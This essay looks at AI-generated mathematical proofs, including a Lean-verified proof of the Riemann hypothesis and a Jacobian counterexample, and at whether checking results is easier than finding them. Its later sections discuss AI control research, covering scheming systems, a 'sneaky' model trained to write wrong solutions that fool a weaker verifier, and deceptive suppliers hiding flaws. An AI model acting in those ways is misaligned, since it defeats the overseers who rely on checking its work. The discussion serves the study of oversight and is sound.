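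This does not cast doubt on the theorem, and neither would a mistake in the written proof, because the Lean proof does not depend on it. The written proof may also be correct, but people need to check it separately. Someone who studies it to learn why the theorem is true cannot assume that a computer has checked each step.

Mathematicians can reduce this risk by linking each lemma in a paper to the Lean theorem that proves it. A reader could then see where the paper's argument differs from the Lean proof.

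### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. On November 20, 2026, he published about 17 million lines of Lean code proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, he had reached the result four days earlier after many rounds of work with Claude, in which his own expertise played a major part. His attempts to get a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. He thought it would be inappropriate to post that much "slop", so he released only the code and a four-page announcement.

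The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For real *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained this statement, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is ½. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the *n* + 1 is needed to make the excluded negative values begin at −2. The zeta function is undefined at *s* = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement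 before anyone had a proof of it.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, ran the other checks with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists those that finished on the first day:

| Finished (UTC) | Check |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile |
| 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every file a second time |
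| 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the complete exported proof |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts the exported proof, and finds that its theorems match the trusted statements |
| 21:55 | Lean4lean, another checker, accepts every file |

The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte file that contains only the logical steps, with no program to run. The absence of a program matters because in July a user, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found that malicious code running alongside the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. According to the notes for the release that fixed the bug, it did not affect checks made with Comparator (Lean, 2026).

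Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron (a translation of con-leche into another programming language) that came with Lean could not handle one definition in the proof and produced no result, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. He used an Anthropic tool to help run checks on an Anthropic employee's proof. That would be a concern if his checks were the only ones, but dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got an identical exported file.

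The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions and declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then, con-ron and Lean's official kernel had also accepted the exported file.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's comparison included the generalized version, but the formal statement of that version comes from Alpöge's own files rather than Mathlib. People can easily check the statement, because it is short and pengowray translates it into one English sentence in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

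The whole process of checking the Riemann proof took about a day, compared with about two months for Apéry's much shorter proof. It was faster because nobody had to follow the argument. Anyone who still thinks the proof is wrong has to say which of the four answers is mistaken, so there is far less to argue about than there is between Mochizuki's critics and supporters.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

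On the day Alpöge released his code, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge had produced all three with heavy use of AI, two of them with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. Each came with a Lean proof.

The first is a proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can blow up. Matei Coiculescu also co-wrote it, and people can read it as they would an ordinary proof.

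Second place goes to a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao says the general strategy is clear. The authors computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and proved that an exact solution lies close to it. But the paper still needs a proper write-up.

After a first look at the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Tao thought it used the full power of the Langlands program, a large web of connections between number theory and other fields. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

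A computer can check a proof equally well whether or not anyone understands it, so this is not a ranking of certainty. Hales's referees, by contrast, could follow his strategy but could not check all the calculations.

Many mathematicians seem ready to accept the Riemann hypothesis because of the certificate. Quanta Magazine predicted that they would accept it before anyone fully understood the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to hold up because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, according to Torres, but he also thought extracting the ideas would take years.

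The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede don't think a certificate is enough. *After Math* (2026), which they wrote about the Navier-Stokes announcement in September, distinguishes two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof shows people why the theorem is true, through ideas they can explain to each other and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of these ideas, so mathematicians rarely had to choose between the two. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede call the result an answer rather than a solution.

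They also think that an intelligible argument without a complete logical proof can hold mathematics back, and they accept that Lean makes a theorem certain. Their complaint is that mathematicians need more than certainty. Someone who agrees with them and refuses to call Alpöge's code a proof has not made a false rejection, because that person is not claiming that the Riemann hypothesis is false or that the code contains a mistake.

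De Toffoli and Duede add an argument about trust in a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Readers can in principle go through an ordinary proof themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem. A person cannot read 17 million lines, so they have to trust the software. This difference is real but smaller in practice, because mathematicians already rely on many theorems they have never checked. By contrast, anyone with a large enough computer can run con-leche on the Riemann proof in about four minutes.

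The argument about understanding is stronger. Mathematicians hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would bring methods they could use on other problems, and so far nobody can take such a method from Alpöge's code. But "empty" goes too far, because many published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

It is also unclear whether the proof will stay unreadable. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. Readers have begun to map the code and match its parts to the steps in his announcement. On pengowray's map, software sorts the files by field, but its sorting matches a language model's only about half the time. Tao expects the work to take a while, but points out that mathematicians at least have a human author they can ask.

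## Is checking a result easier than finding it?

If checking a result is usually much easier than finding it, people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, because they only have to judge what the systems produce. Some AI safety researchers rely on this argument. Others reply, citing the history of science, that experts have often judged results badly.

### The Jacobian counterexample

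In one of the clearest examples, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about *polynomial maps*, which move each point of a space by adding and multiplying its coordinates. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches the space around a point. Where it is not zero, the map does not crush or fold the space. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Nothing can undo a map that sends two points to the same place, so a counterexample needs only a constant nonzero determinant and one such pair of points.

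Alpöge's map works in three dimensions. To shorten the formulas, let *u* = 1 + *xy* and *v* = 4 + 3*xy*. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- First: *u*³*z* + *y*²*uv*
- Second: *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²*v*
- Third: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

For the point (0, 0, −1/4), *u* is 1 and every term that contains *x* or *y* vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so *u* and *v* are both −1/2:

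- First: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- Second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- Third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes a longer calculation, but a computer algebra program can do it at once.

Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (the post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip), and all of them must be zero. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a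 map.

Mathematicians had good reason to distrust news about the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) reports that two famous mathematicians in the field, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, had each claimed a proof that turned out to contain a subtle error. Soon after the announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the announcement.

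The doubts hardly mattered, because checking the map took so little effort. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry has the same date as Alpöge's announcement, and they note that a Lean verification also appeared that day.

### Christiano, Wentworth and the halting program

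In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve, though anyone can check a completed grid. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that checking is much easier than finding in virtually every field. It is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known facts than to invent the theory, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. Christiano admits that the evidence is less objective in fields such as philosophy, but he expects checking to be much easier there too, particularly if authors have to justify their claims convincingly.

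John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get the intuition that checking is easier from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running, or halts. This is easy, since a program that prints a single number will do. But no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts. For example, a program might search through all possible proofs for a contradiction in arithmetic and stop only if it finds one.

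A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that a customer doesn't have to accept such a program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, you can send back the program and ask for one that obviously halts.

A defender of the post replied that this works only if the supplier is not trying to fool you. A deceptive supplier will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. The commenter answered that people can get help. Finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but if an AI system points one out, people can usually confirm it easily by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries in a contest for code with hidden flaws, and found that people without much expertise could recognize the flaws once someone pointed them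 out.

Another reader saw a limit to this. A person can confirm each flaw that an AI system reports in a program, but fixing them all doesn't show that there are no others, which someone who wants to use the program needs to know.

The argument also depends on what the finder provides. A commenter gave the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but someone who receives only 3,233 has to factor it, which becomes impractical for numbers with many hundreds of digits. If the finder also supplies the two primes, checking is quick even for very large numbers. Heegner's readers were more like someone who has only the product, because he left out steps they needed, and AlphaGo gave no explanation for move 37.

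Wentworth's halting program refutes the claim that checking a result is always easier than finding it, but Christiano needs only the weaker claim that people can insist on work they can check. In mathematics, people can increasingly do this by asking for a formal proof. Wentworth later guessed, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, that their disagreement about checking explains most of the difference between their views of AI.

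### Kempe's four colors

Experts can also check an argument and miss the mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it, and Kempe won great acclaim. The proof was wrong, but no one showed this for eleven years.

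Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbors. Kempe removed such a country, colored the rest of the map with four colors, and put the country back. If its neighbors had only three colors among them, he could give it the fourth. Otherwise he had to recolor some of the neighbors.

Suppose the country has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Starting at the red neighbor, you can follow the chain of all connected countries that are red or green. If the chain does not reach the green neighbor, you can swap the two colors throughout the chain. The red neighbor becomes green, which frees red. If the chain does reach the green neighbor, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. You can then swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbor, which frees blue.

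Kempe's mistake was in the case of a country with five neighbors, two of them blue. To free blue for that country, he sometimes swapped the colors in two chains at once, a blue-green chain from one blue neighbor and a blue-yellow chain from the other. Either swap works by itself. But a green country in one chain can border a yellow country in the other, and the two swaps then turn both countries blue. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens.

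Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, suggests two reasons why nobody noticed the flaw. Kempe's paper is almost entirely prose, and none of its 16 simple diagrams shows the method at work on a complicated map. A third reason is that the theorem is true, so no one could produce a map that needed five colors.

Once Heawood had published his map, mathematicians could easily confirm the error, but they had wrongly believed the proof was correct for eleven years. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument over security holes. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not repair the proof. He had not tried to deceive anyone, and his method of swapping chains was good enough that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used it in their 1976 proof of the theorem.

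### How strict a judge should be

A judge can be stricter to avoid errors like Kempe's, but whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of the claims are right. Suppose a strict judge accepts 60% of right claims and 0.5% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 95% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. Each judges 1,000 claims from a source that is rarely right and 1,000 from one that is usually right.

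| Judge | Right claims among the 1,000 | Right claims lost | Wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 8 | about 5 |
| Lenient | 20 | 1 | 196 |
| Strict | 900 | 360 | about 1 |
| Lenient | 900 | 45 | 20 |

If only 20 claims are right, as might happen with amateur proofs of a famous conjecture, the strict judge is much more useful, because the lenient judge accepts 215 claims, of which only 19 are right. With 900 right claims, however, the strict judge rejects 315 more right results than the lenient one to keep out about 20 wrong ones. That may still be sensible if a single wrong result could cause a disaster, but it is a poor policy for a mathematics journal.

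Experts who have learned to be strict by dealing with cranks will therefore reject too much from a reliable source. They may not notice, because few people reexamine rejected work. The opposite mistake is to be too lenient with a source that only seems reliable. Experts can't choose the right standard until they know whether the source is reliable.

One way to estimate how often a source is right is to check a random sample of its claims very thoroughly. If 45 of 50 are right, the share for all its claims is probably between about 79% and 96%. For AI systems, which change within months, the estimate soon goes out of date. A standard that suited the models that failed most of the First Proof problems may be far too strict for their successors. The sample also has to resemble the claims that people want to judge, because a system's record on problems with checkable answers may be a poor guide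 to its work on problems without them.

### Alignment research without a final score

This last difficulty is serious for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A leading proposal for aligning very powerful AI is to let AI systems do more and more of this research, but people would then have to judge the results.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks that how well people can check research depends on its type (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). Work that aims to improve a number is easiest to judge. Ordinary science is harder, but researchers can use experiments to correct mistakes, and mathematicians are fairly good at checking proofs. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether a safety argument is sound. People can judge such work only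 by thinking and arguing about it, which has left many disagreements in philosophy and politics unresolved.

Some alignment research produces a score. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that worked on ten measurable failures, including deception. The agents found training methods that improved models' scores without making the models less capable, and the best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But someone still has to decide whether a good score means a model is safe. The disagreements in the TASTE experiment suggest that researchers' opinions are a weak substitute for a score.

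Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) could be badly wrong even if the AI systems that helped produce it were not trying to deceive anyone.

Training rewards an AI system for work that people approve of. If reviewers reliably catch some kinds of mistakes and miss others, the system learns to avoid only the kinds they catch, so its remaining mistakes will be the ones that people are worst at noticing. An experiment with errors planted by other people could therefore overstate how well reviewers would check AI research.

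Another problem is combining the evidence. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Someone who checked each paper separately might never notice the shared assumption.

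Bowkis and colleagues also say that human judgment has been consistently unreliable in the history of science, citing the aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travel through. Their claim is too harsh overall, because many of the doubts about ulcers and continental drift were reasonable when experts first raised them, and most experts changed their minds when decisive evidence arrived.

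They argue more convincingly that this kind of correction may not be available for AI. Doctors could test antibiotics on a hundred ulcer patients and see whose ulcers came back, but a company cannot safely release a possibly dangerous AI system to test its safety estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the harm may come before anyone can correct it.

Carlsmith agrees that a mistake here could do much more harm than one in ordinary research, but he sees ways to make people better judges. They can examine how a system produced its work as well as the work itself. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, and would find it less convincing from a superintelligent suspect. Similarly, researchers trust a colleague's paper partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. To trust an AI system in this way, they need evidence about its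 motives, for example from studying how it behaves in many situations or how its neural network works.

Carlsmith also suggests testing supervision methods on questions whose answers are known. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reach the same results. If they can't, people should not expect the same method to work on alignment research that nobody understands. Success would be weaker evidence, because conceptual research has few agreed answers to test against, and a scheming system might behave well only during the test.

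### AI critics as an aid to human judges

The commenter who thought AI systems could point out security holes was describing one of the main proposals for helping human judges. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for it. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people who read AI-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. But most people can judge a summary, and critiques may not help an expert reading a long proof as much.

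A critic can also be wrong, so another proposal is to have two AI systems debate in front of a judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Several experiments have found that judges reach the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. But Recchia and colleagues point out that a system may recognize the best answer without being able to explain why it is best, which gives it a reason to defend a worse answer that is easier to justify. A program that had to justify its moves to Go professionals in 2016 might never have played move 37.

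AI systems can also learn to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could verify, and trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. The first model's solutions became clearer, but it solved slightly fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

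Most of these studies measure whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the real mistake. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error may reject a sound one for the same reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore collected correct and flawed solutions in five areas, including medicine and mathematics, and had experts mark the errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar idea to published science by having 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, because two reviews can give a paper the same score for different reasons.

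Even a good critique may make human judges less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small trial with a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The conference's reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who read the same AI critique scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have helped them judge the paper more accurately, or they may simply have followed it, and one paper is not enough to tell. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence of the paper's quality than agreement among four people who had formed their own views. An editor could reduce this risk by asking reviewers for a verdict both before and after showing them the AI's critique.
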